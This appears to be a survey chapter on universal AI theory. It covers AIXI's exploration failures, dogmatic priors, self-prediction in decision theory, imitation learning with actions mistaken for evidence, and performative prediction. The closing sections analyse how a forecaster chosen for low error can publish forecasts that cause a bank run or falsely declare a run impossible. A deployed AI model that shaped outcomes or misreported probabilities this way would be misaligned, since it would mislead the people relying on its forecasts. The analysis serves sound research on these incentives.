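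AIXI is right to refuse to try B at odds of 16 to 1 against if those odds are accurate. In 17 such situations, trying B would gain 5 in one case and lose 0.5 in each of the other 16, for a net loss of 3. But the odds come from program lengths on a particular machine, and an agent that doesn't try B never gets the evidence that could correct them.

### AIXI stops exploring

An agent that starts out ignorant can't be expected to act well at once, so researchers ask whether it eventually does. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference between its expected future reward and the best achievable shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that difference over time shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes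 forever as long as they become rare enough.

In 2004, Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* extended the negative result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

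A variation on the lever example shows why an agent fails if it stops exploring. Suppose B either always pays 0, or pays 0 up to some step and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "B never pays", 1/4 to "B pays from step 1", 1/8 to "B pays from step 2", and so on. Each time it pulls B and gets nothing, it rules out every hypothesis in which B would already be paying, so the probability it gives to "B never pays" rises.

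If the agent pulls B at step 4 and gets nothing, the chance that B will ever pay falls to 1/17, which is below 1/11, so the agent never pulls B again. If B starts to pay at step 5 or later, the agent will not find out. Changing the prior can postpone the last pull of B but can't prevent it, as long as "B never pays" has some positive probability. The probabilities of all the starting steps add up to at most 1, so after enough failures the probability left on later steps must fall below any fixed threshold.

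Nothing irreversible happens in this example. The agent could discover its mistake at any time for the price of half a unit of reward.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy (a rule that gives an action for every history). They take a computable policy and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. The first time the agent deviates, the reward falls to 0 and stays there. They then give this environment a large share of the prior. They call the result a dogmatic prior because the prospect of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

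For example, if expected future reward is measured from 0 to 1 and the punishing environment has 10/11 of the total weight, disobedience is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would earn the maximum reward in every other environment. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from obedience therefore obeys. While the agent obeys, the punishing environment assigns the same probabilities to observations as the ordinary mixture does, so no observation reduces its share of the weight. The theorem requires only that the policy be computable and that the agent continue to expect more than the chosen minimum from following it.

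Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the doctrine is a policy that gets every third bit right, the agent follows it and earns a third of the possible reward, although guessing at random would earn half. The threat works only because the agent takes later rewards into account. An agent that maximises only its next reward is unaffected and learns to predict the sequence.

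The same prior would barely harm a pure forecaster. In this construction, it still gives the ordinary universal mixture a weight of 1/20, so the forecaster's total log loss rises by at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. An agent with that prior may follow the doctrine forever. This is the clearest example of a result that holds for forecasters but fails for agents, since changing the machine adds at most a constant to a forecaster's total log loss.

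Leike and Hutter say that the machines they use to build these priors should count as unnatural. One remedy is to require a machine that a standard machine can simulate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. The problem also doesn't depend on contrived priors. In the two-lever example, an ordinary difference of four bits was enough to keep the agent from ever trying B. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not include the agent's own mixture, by pairing every environment with a twin that punishes the agent.

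AIXI's one remaining optimality guarantee was Hutter's proof that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This is because if two policies ever act differently, some environment rewards the first forever from that point on and punishes the second.

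In one exception to these negative results, the environment has a limited set of states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it gets older. The ordinary Bayesian policy is then strongly asymptotically optimal, because mistakes are reversible and a sufficiently far-sighted agent always has enough future left to make a trial worthwhile.

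### What agents can achieve

Beyond AIXI, Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no agent with a deterministic policy (one that always acts the same way after the same history) can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

The proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up always pays 0.5 and down always pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, playing down three times in a row reduces the agent's expected future reward from 0.5 to about 0.36. A strongly optimal agent's shortfall must shrink to zero, so it can do this only a finite number of times. Someone who knows the agent's policy can therefore design a second environment that is identical except that, after the last such run, three more downs in a row would unlock a reward of 1. The agent never plays them, so it sees exactly what it saw in the first environment.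 Playing them would be worth 0.81, but the agent stays at 0.5.

They also showed that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, using an environment that simulates the agent and gives a reward of 1 for whichever action the agent does not take. Putnam used the same argument against computable forecasters, and in both cases the ideal must be uncomputable to escape it. Even with unlimited computation, an agent fails if it looks ahead roughly as many steps as it has already taken. It would repeatedly need to explore for as long as its whole past, and the reward it loses by exploring would never become negligible.

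For an agent with a constant discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter found a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal, at least in deterministic environments. The agent acts on the first hypothesis in a fixed list that fits everything seen so far. At step t, it also has a probability of 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. The bursts keep recurring, but they take up a shrinking fraction of the agent's time. Lattimore and Hutter believed that AIXI would also be weakly asymptotically optimal with similar bursts added.

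### Agents built to explore

Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, is a simpler way to make a Bayesian agent explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. In the two-lever example, an agent that gives "B pays 1" a probability of 1/17 would draw that hypothesis once in 17 draws on average. It would have a 95% chance of trying B within 50 draws, whereas AIXI, with the same beliefs, never tries it.

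Jan Leike, Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Marcus Hutter proved in 2016 that the Thompson sampling agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. The true hypothesis keeps a positive probability, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning what the best policy leads to. If a false hypothesis predicts an even better outcome, the agent discovers the error when it draws that hypothesis and acts on it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still names Thompson sampling as a way to reduce AIXI's problem.

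Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, describe an agent that has no reward and instead chooses the actions it expects to give it the most information about which environment it is in. It would pull B at once, for an expected gain of about 0.32 bits, and would then have nothing more to learn from either lever. They proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. It also does not count random noise as information, and it avoids traps because there is nothing left to learn in them.

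This agent is probably the closest thing in the literature to a Solomonoff forecaster that controls its own data. It looks for surprises, unlike the forecaster that would choose to watch a blank wall. But someone still has to decide that knowledge of the environment is worth having.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, an agent that seeks both knowledge and reward. Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does. At every step it also has some chance of joining an "expedition", a plan of one or more steps that would give it as much information as possible. The more information it expects from the expedition, the more likely it is to join.

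The negative result about strong optimality does not apply to Inq, because Inq acts partly at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops. The exploratory runs need careful design, however. If Inq committed to three downs in a row each time it started a run, its prospects would drop sharply at the start of every run, infinitely many times. If it decided afresh at each step with probability 1/t, it would almost never complete a run, since the chance of three downs in a row is roughly 1/t³ and the expected number of completed runs over all time is only about 1.2.

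Inq therefore decides afresh at each step, but its probability of exploring depends on the expected information rather than the time elapsed. For a three-step expedition, the probability can reach 1/36 at each step, which gives Inq about one chance in 47,000 of completing the expedition from any given start. That chance stays the same as long as the expected information is high enough, so Inq eventually completes the expedition. Cohen and colleagues chose a prior with finite uncertainty, so Inq can learn only a finite amount and its exploration dies out. By then, it can predict the result of any course of action over a fixed number of steps.

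The proof assumes that the true environment is computable and that the agent does not plan further and further ahead as it ages. Under those conditions, Inq achieves what Lattimore and Hutter had shown to be impossible for deterministic agents. No real computer could run Inq or AIXI.

### The danger of trying everything

An agent can satisfy these definitions by falling into a trap it can't escape. The definitions compare its prospects with the best that any agent could do from its current position. Every policy does equally badly in the trap, so the agent is now acting optimally. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011 and thought it unavoidable when learning in environments with traps.

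Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any event, such as the agent's destruction, is certain either to happen or eventually to go out of reach. An event is out of reach when no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan would have at least a fixed chance of bringing it about. They proved a similar result for weakly optimal agents.

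For a guarantee to hold in every computable environment, the agent must keep trying everything, because it can never be sure that another visit to the cliff edge won't reveal a reward that earlier visits missed. If each visit carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent's chance of survival is about 0.7% after 500 visits and keeps falling as it makes more.

The agent survives only if it loses every opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program has no way to destroy itself, and this does it no harm. But a person or an autopilot that permanently lost every means of destroying itself would also have lost most of its other abilities.

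The theorem assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward for ever, because an agent already receiving such a reward could reasonably stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that, even without this assumption, the result holds for all the asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues think the field may have badly misunderstood safe exploration because of this assumption. Exploring less does not fully solve the problem either. An agent that explores at random with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something that is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because it can expect to explore at those steps only about once in its lifetime.

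It therefore seems wrong to treat asymptotic optimality as the standard AIXI should have met. AIXI may stop exploring because it estimates that the remaining chance of a better reward is too small to justify the risk, which is sensible when the danger is real. The weakness is that this estimate depends on a prior that AIXI may never test. Leike and Hutter criticise the exploring agent BayesExp for the opposite problem, because it takes actions that are very likely, by its own estimate, to be harmful or dangerous.

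Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise, an agent called Mentee that leaves its exploration to a mentor. The mentor sometimes chooses the actions, with a probability that depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

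Mentee learns about risky actions much as a pure forecaster does, from a record of what somebody else chose to do. It gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy, because it may never learn about an option the mentor doesn't try.

### The anvil

Each program in AIXI's formula receives actions and returns percepts. The agent itself is not part of any program, and critics argue that this leaves it unable to represent its own destruction. Rob Bensinger presents this objection in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), an essay on LessWrong. If AIXI had a robot body and an anvil, it might drop the anvil on its own computer to find out what it would see next. Its hypotheses can include a dark screen or a run of zero rewards, but not the end of the computation that chooses its actions.

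No program in the sum could accurately describe the computer either, because the programs are all computable and AIXI is not. The objection is therefore correct about what AIXI can literally represent.

It is less clear that AIXI would drop the anvil on its own head. One possible hypothesis is a program that prints zero rewards forever after the anvil falls, and an agent that believes it will keep the anvil away from its head. Some programs in the mixture stop printing percepts at some point. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If death counts as zero reward, an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 tries to stay alive, while one whose rewards lie between −1 and 0 may prefer to die. They also proved that the agent becomes more confident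 of survival the longer it lives, because every step it survives is evidence against the programs that would have stopped by then.

In *Free Will and Dodging Anvils* (2024), the AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth replies to the objection. He accepts that AIXI has no hypothesis in which it runs on a computer inside its environment. He reports that Hutter nevertheless insists AIXI would avoid the anvil, and points out that people who believed in immaterial souls managed to look after their bodies. Wyeth and Hutter traced their disagreement to what to record in AIXI's history when something interferes with its computer.

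Suppose a stray current makes the robot's arm move. If the history records the movement as AIXI's own action, AIXI treats it as a free choice and learns nothing about the current. If the history instead records the action that the formula would have chosen, it shows AIXI "choosing" to keep still and the arm moving anyway. AIXI can then learn that damage to a certain box in the room stops its choices from having their usual effects. It can learn to protect the box without representing that the box computes its actions.

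This reply is reasonable, but it works only if AIXI has already suffered minor damage or seen similar machines break. Dropping the anvil is an action AIXI has never tried, and its result is irreversible. Whether AIXI avoids it depends on its prior and what it has seen, and no theorem guarantees that those will be adequate. The same is true of people, although evolution has given them some useful innate fears.

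### What capable agents must be able to predict

The results about AIXI concern whether a forecaster makes a good agent. Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and their colleagues asked, conversely, whether a good agent must contain a forecaster.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in a world described by a causal model. The agent is told about any intervention on the world's variables before it decides. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent makes the best decision under every intervention in a wide range, one can work out the causal model from its decisions alone. If its decisions are only nearly the best, one can still work out an approximate model.

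We can reconstruct an agent's whole causal model by telling it about enough different interventions and observing how it acts. Suppose an agent carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%, and it never rains when air pressure is high. We tell the agent that somebody will set the pressure to low with a certain probability and to high otherwise. If it starts to carry the umbrella once the probability of low pressure passes 40%, it must put the chance of rain at low pressure at 75%, since 0.4 × 0.75 is 0.3. If we tell it that somebody will push the barometer's needle down and it leaves the umbrella at home, we can infer that it does not believe the needle causes rain.

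The theorem requires that the best decision depend on what the interventions change, and it holds for almost all causal models. It also assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine how well it turns out, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the rain. In that respect the agent resembles a pure forecaster that bets on its forecasts. The agent must have a causal model because it is required to do well under interventions, and the causal hierarchy theorem implies that it could not have learned such a model from passive observation without further assumptions.

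The later paper *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt, 2025) deals with agents whose actions do change the world and who can pursue many different goals, including goals with many successive stages. It proves that if such an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, one can estimate the probability of each result of each action in each state from the agent's choices. The longer the sequences of goals the agent can handle, the more accurate these estimates can be.

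In the proof, the agent chooses between bets on its own future. Suppose pressing a button opens a hatch 70% of the time. We let the agent aim for the hatch to open either at most six times in ten presses or more than six times, and it signals its choice with its first move. A good agent chooses "more than six", which has a probability of 65%. If we raise the threshold to seven, it chooses "at most seven", which has a probability of 62%. We can infer from this switch that the hatch opens roughly 70% of the time, and using more presses makes the estimate more precise.

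Here the agent must see the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states and fixed rules, and must be able to reach every state from every other. These conditions exclude the irreversible buttons and the anvil. The conclusion also fails for agents that care only about the next step, because they can act perfectly without their choices revealing those probabilities.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior follows one doctrine for one reward and would fail at most other goals, so it is not a counterexample. An agent that can handle all of these goals needs to know what would happen if it took actions it does not normally take, and AIXI can lack that knowledge.

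The theorem shows that the agent "contains" the probabilities only in the sense that somebody could recover them by questioning it. It does not show that the agent stores them in any particular form or consults them when it acts. Even an enormous table listing the right choice for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The theorem also does not show where the knowledge came from. The agent may have explored, or its designers may have given it a record of other people's experiments, which is the only way a pure forecaster could get that knowledge.

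## Models of forecasts that are or influence actions

AIXI forecasts what it will perceive after each action it might take, but not which action it will take, because its formula treats actions as inputs. A forecaster that read the whole history, including actions, would also assign a probability to the next action. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether someone can sensibly assign probabilities to her own actions while she is still deciding, and the same question arises for an agent built from a forecaster.

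### Forecasting one's own choice

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. One of the two reasons he gives in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) is that an agent doesn't need these probabilities to decide. She needs to know how probable the results of each act are and how much she would like them. She then picks the act she likes most, however likely she was to pick it. AIXI fits this principle, since it has probabilities for percepts given actions but none for the actions themselves.

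Spohn's other reason concerns betting. Many theorists measure a person's probability for an event by the bets she would accept. Someone who will pay at most £6 for a bet that wins £10 gives the event a probability of 60%. Suppose staying at home rather than going to a party is worth £4 to Anna. If a bet that she will go costs £10 and pays £15, she gains £5 by accepting it and going, so she does both. If the bet costs £4 and pays £6, she would gain only £2, so she refuses it and stays at home.

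Both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so someone who was only estimating a probability would accept both or refuse both. Anna's answers depend on how much she stands to gain, so they don't measure how likely she thinks she is to go. The amounts come from *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, in which Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument in order to criticise it.

People say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn interprets this as a forecast about circumstances. The speaker thinks it unlikely that a warm day, a change of fashion or an offer of a thousand marks will make shorts the best choice. The remark is out of place once he is deciding what to wear.

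The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up the view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that Anna should be willing to pay anything up to £10 for a bet that wins £10 if she stays at home, because she prefers to stay and can make sure of winning. If her betting price is her probability, she is certain that she will stay. But then going to the party is no longer a possibility for her, and she has nothing left to decide. The same would happen in every decision, so the rules of rational choice would never exclude an option that was still open. Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to her options while choosing between them.

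Rabinowicz replies that Anna may be willing to both bet and stay without being willing to make the bet by itself. For example, a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he should not accelerate. Levi answers that Anna controls both the bet and the act, and that if she doubts she will stay, she is guessing what she will do instead of deciding.

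Rabinowicz grants that betting can't measure Anna's probability here, because the offer gives her a new reason to act. He concludes that the measuring method has failed, and he seems right. A thermometer that heats the water it measures will give a bad reading, but the water still has a temperature. He also describes an offer that would give her no extra reason to go or to stay. Anna agrees to trade a bet at a stated price, with no idea whether the other person will make her buy or sell. If she is cautious, she will agree only when the price matches her probability.

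Rabinowicz responds to the charge that these probabilities are useless by suggesting that they help people decide which options are worth considering. They can also explain why people waver. In a well-known puzzle, a man believes that Death has predicted whether he will flee to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting there. As he leans towards Aleppo, he thinks Death is more likely to be there, so Damascus looks better. The reverse happens as he leans towards Damascus.

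Levi's 2007 position is weaker than his slogan. He allows that Anna could have probabilities for her options without contradiction, as long as she does not use them to calculate what the options are worth, but he thinks the probabilities would then serve no purpose.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the thesis altogether. He points out that propositions without probabilities would cause trouble for the foundations of Bayesian reasoning, and on Levi's view they would appear whenever anyone deliberated. For instance, the usual definition of the probability of a result given an act divides by the probability of the act. Rabinowicz thinks that decision theory could manage with the conditional probabilities alone. AIXI shows that this is at least mathematically possible.

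Much of the dispute over whether an agent can forecast her own present choice may be about words. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, start from the model of Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined degrees of belief by the gambles a person would choose. They compare his agent's choices to a row of switches that she sets. A bet on the position of one switch just adds a reward for setting it that way, so it can't reveal her belief about the switch. But if she carries a digital assistant that watches her and forecasts her choices, she and the assistant together have probabilities for her acts. Whether "the agent" can forecast her choice then depends on whether the assistant counts as part of her.

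Liu and Price find a similar underlying agreement between Levi's supporters and Jim Joyce, another critic of Levi. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief, so he thinks people do have beliefs about what they are about to do. But he also holds that while a rational agent is deciding, she may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, and Levi's supporters want much the same thing. The lesson for someone designing an agent is that a forecast of the agent's next action is harmless as long as the agent does not treat it as a reason for choosing that action or as evidence about the world.

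Other people can also forecast the choice, though perhaps not always. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the further claim that even full information about a free agent who decides without any element of chance will not always be enough to predict her. A simple case would be a woman who asks for the forecast and does the opposite. Any forecast she hears will be wrong, though an observer who keeps his forecast to himself could be right every time.

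### The prize and the frog

A model that learns to predict an expert can imitate one by taking whatever action it predicts the expert would take, so its forecast becomes its action. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that this method can fail even when the predictions are perfect.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from records that show which box he opened and what he found, but not what he knew. Given that he opens box 1, the model correctly assigns probability 1 to the prize being there.

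Now the model takes the expert's place, with no information about the boxes. It predicts that he would open each box with a probability of 50%, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it adds "box 1" to its history as though the expert had chosen it, it then assigns a probability of 100% to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box.

| | Chance that the prize is in box 1 | Predicted chance of winning |
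|---|---|---|
| Before the pick | 50% | – |
| After picking box 1, with the pick as evidence | 100% | 100% |
| After picking box 1, with the pick as an intervention | 50% | 50% |

The expert's choice depends on where the prize is, so it is evidence about the prize. The model's random pick does not, and the model should treat it as an intervention. In the usual notation, θ is the position of the prize, a is the pick, o is what the model finds in the box, and do(a) marks the pick as an intervention. The two ways of updating are

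$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The correction removes a single factor, the probability that the expert would have picked a if the prize were at θ. The model can still learn from what happens next. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it can infer that the prize is in box 2.

In longer tasks, the mistake can outweigh evidence from real results. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. A somewhat erratic expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as probable if another arm is best, so the chance that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But a model that counts its own pull as evidence also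 multiplies the odds for arm 3 by six, so the chance rises to 33%.

Each method had three runs of 20 pulls. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, one run settled on the best arm and the other two settled on bad ones. One of those two pulled arm 3 in 19 of its 20 rounds, although it won only five times in total. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it chose the best arm in 14 of the last 15 pulls across the three runs. Six short runs can only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

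The corrected method is Thompson sampling, which the earlier proofs used to make Bayesian agents explore. Here the model tries different arms because it is imitating someone who knows more than it does, and its uncertainty about what that person knows makes its actions vary. Nobody has given it a reward to maximise or told it to explore.

This does not mean that a pure forecaster can become a good agent by itself. The correction requires knowing that the prize was in place before the expert chose. If somebody put the prize in whichever box was opened, the records would look the same, but any box the model picked would contain the prize. As with the barometer, a record of events does not determine what would happen after an intervention. Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not help, because it covers only data from the source that produced the records, and that source included the expert.

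Ortega and colleagues give a training method that works when an expert is available. The model predicts the expert's action and then acts. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what he would have done in the same position, and the less probability the model gave to that action, the larger its penalty. The model therefore never learns to treat its own action as a sign of what the expert knew.

They described the difficulty of learning from recordings alone but did not solve it, and in 2021 they called it an open problem. If the model acts differently from the expert in a recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action does not help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that recording. More recordings do not help either, since every expert in them knew where the prize was.

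The same confusion can arise in conversation. A language model, a system that predicts text one piece at a time, learns from sentences written by people who had information it lacks. Suppose a fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. If it then treats its own sentence as though someone who had seen the menu wrote it, it will mistake its guess for evidence that cheeseburgers are available. Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is small when the model's other observations already reveal what the writers knew. For example, a photograph of the menu would show whether cheeseburgers are on it.

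### Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI

The most direct way to make AIXI forecast its own actions is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, so that it predicts both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted an agent whose actions obey the same laws as everything else, because the original AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world it predicts.

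Joint AIXI calculates the probability of each percept given the actions so far and then plans as AIXI does. But its hypotheses gain weight by predicting its actions as well as its percepts. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight by correctly predicting that the agent would take an action, even if it is wrong about the action's consequences. The model with the two boxes made a similar mistake when it counted its own pick as evidence.

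Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's forecasts can fail in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the total probability that the joint forecaster gives to the actual rewards falls towards zero, so its log loss on them grows without limit. The original AIXI's forecaster keeps that probability above a fixed positive level whatever the actions are, because one of its hypotheses is exactly this environment, with the actions taken as given.

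Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic computable environment, however the actions are chosen. The proof uses the earlier result of Lattimore and colleagues about sequences with predictable even bits, and rescaling again makes a large difference. Wyeth and Hutter think their result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. The result also covers only the actions that the agent takes, so it doesn't guarantee correct predictions about what an untried lever does.

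The failure is a worst case, because Wyeth and Hutter treat AIXI's actions as if an opponent had chosen them. They do this because the actions are harder to compute than any of AIXI's hypotheses. The harmful sequence is uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce it. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent would behave well in reasonable environments. They say Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs is justified because it is so difficult to prove anything about the joint agent.

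Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), forecasts its actions separately. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. Each candidate policy gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well. To choose an action, Self-AIXI estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action now and afterwards behaved as it predicts it will:

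$$a_t=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_t,a)$$

Here h is the history, ξ is the mixture of environments, ζ is the mixture of policies, and Q is the expected future reward. AIXI searches every possible plan, whereas Self-AIXI compares only its immediate options and relies on self-prediction for everything after that.

For example, suppose going right gives an immediate reward of 6, while going left leads to a second choice between rewards of 10 and 0. AIXI goes left because it plans to take the 10. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would take the 10 only half the time, it values left at 5 and goes right. The prediction is wrong, since at the second choice it would compare the two rewards and take the 10. But if it always goes right, it never reaches that choice and may never correct the prediction.

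Self-AIXI therefore assigns probabilities to its actions, including the one it is about to take, but its rule for choosing does not use the probability of that action. Levi would call that probability idle, though he did not object to people forecasting their later choices. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning works similarly, because we plan for the future without knowing which strategy we will follow.

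Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI assumes its policy is independent of its environment. This assumption makes Self-AIXI less general than joint AIXI, but it also prevents the error with the boxes. When Self-AIXI picks box 1 at random, it updates its beliefs about its own policy but keeps its credence about the prize at 50%.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* stresses that this requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers. This is hard to arrange because its own policy depends on a calculation over all the policies it considers. One solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. If a program uses the oracle to predict its own action and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids a contradiction by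 answering at random. Wyeth and Hutter also favour a version of AIXI built on such oracles, because the agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers.

Even though the agent forecasts its own behaviour, convergence also requires exploration, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes and the example of left and right suggests. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) says that the original proof rests on unjustified assumptions. It proposes a Self-AIXI that also explores at random with a small probability, and proves that this agent's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible.

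### When a published forecast changes the event

A pure forecaster takes no actions, but people may read its forecasts. Suppose a newspaper publishes its probability of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the figure is below 50%, most people stay calm and the probability of a run is 10%. If the figure is 50% or more, people become nervous and the probability is 90%.

A forecast of either 10% or 90% is then exactly right if the newspaper publishes it. Both also have an expected squared error of 0.09. After a forecast of 10%, the squared error is 0.81 in the one case in ten when a run occurs and 0.01 otherwise. After a forecast of 90%, it is 0.01 in the nine cases in ten when a run occurs and 0.81 otherwise. The choice matters to depositors, but accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer either forecast.

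With a small change to the example, the forecast that causes a bank run has the lower expected error. If a high forecast raised the probability of a run to 0.99, publishing 99% would have an expected squared error of 0.0099, about a ninth of the error from publishing 10%. A system that selected its forecasts for low expected error would then cause the run, even though its objective has nothing to do with banks. It would reduce its error by making the outcome easier to predict, as the forecaster with a choice of cameras did when it turned to the blank wall.

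In other cases no published forecast can be right. If the central bank steps in whenever the forecast probability of a run is 0.5 or more, the actual probability might be 0.9 after a forecast below 0.5 and 0.1 after any other. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.4. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public forecast must exist if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. For a single probability, this is because a graph of the resulting probability against the published one has no jumps, so it must somewhere meet the diagonal where the two are equal.

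### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt turned these observations into a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a predictive model stable if it is the best model for the data that appear once people are using it, and optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that its own use would produce. Finding the optimal model requires comparing what would happen if different models were used.

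Suppose the probability of a run is 20% plus half the probability the newspaper publishes. The stable forecast is 40%, since 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. A newspaper that starts at 80%, observes how often runs occur, and publishes that frequency as its next forecast will move to 60%, then 50%, then 45%, approaching 40%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is curved strongly enough.

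If people overreact to forecasts, repeated retraining may never settle on a stable one. Suppose the probability of a traffic jam is 110% minus 1.2 times the published forecast, because drivers avoid roads when they expect jams. A forecast of 50% would be accurate. But a forecaster that starts at 60% and is retrained on the results moves to 38%, then 64%, then 33%, getting further from 50% each time.

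The optimal forecast in the bank example is quite different from the stable one. If the newspaper publishes p, the true probability of a run is q = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the expected squared error is

$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2 \;=\; 0.2+0.1p$$

The expected error is lowest when p is 0, so the newspaper does best by announcing that a run is impossible, even though the true probability is then 20%. Its expected error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 40%. The lower forecast makes runs rarer and so easier to predict, which outweighs the penalty for getting the probability wrong.

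Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability, provided the report does not affect the event. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson studied reports that can affect the event. They proved that the reports with the best expected scores generally do not match what the forecaster would believe after making them.

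A short calculation shows why. Let f(p) be the true probability after a report of p, and let G(p) be the average score of someone who reports p when p is the true probability. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, and both functions are smooth, it satisfies

$$p-f(p)\;=\;f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

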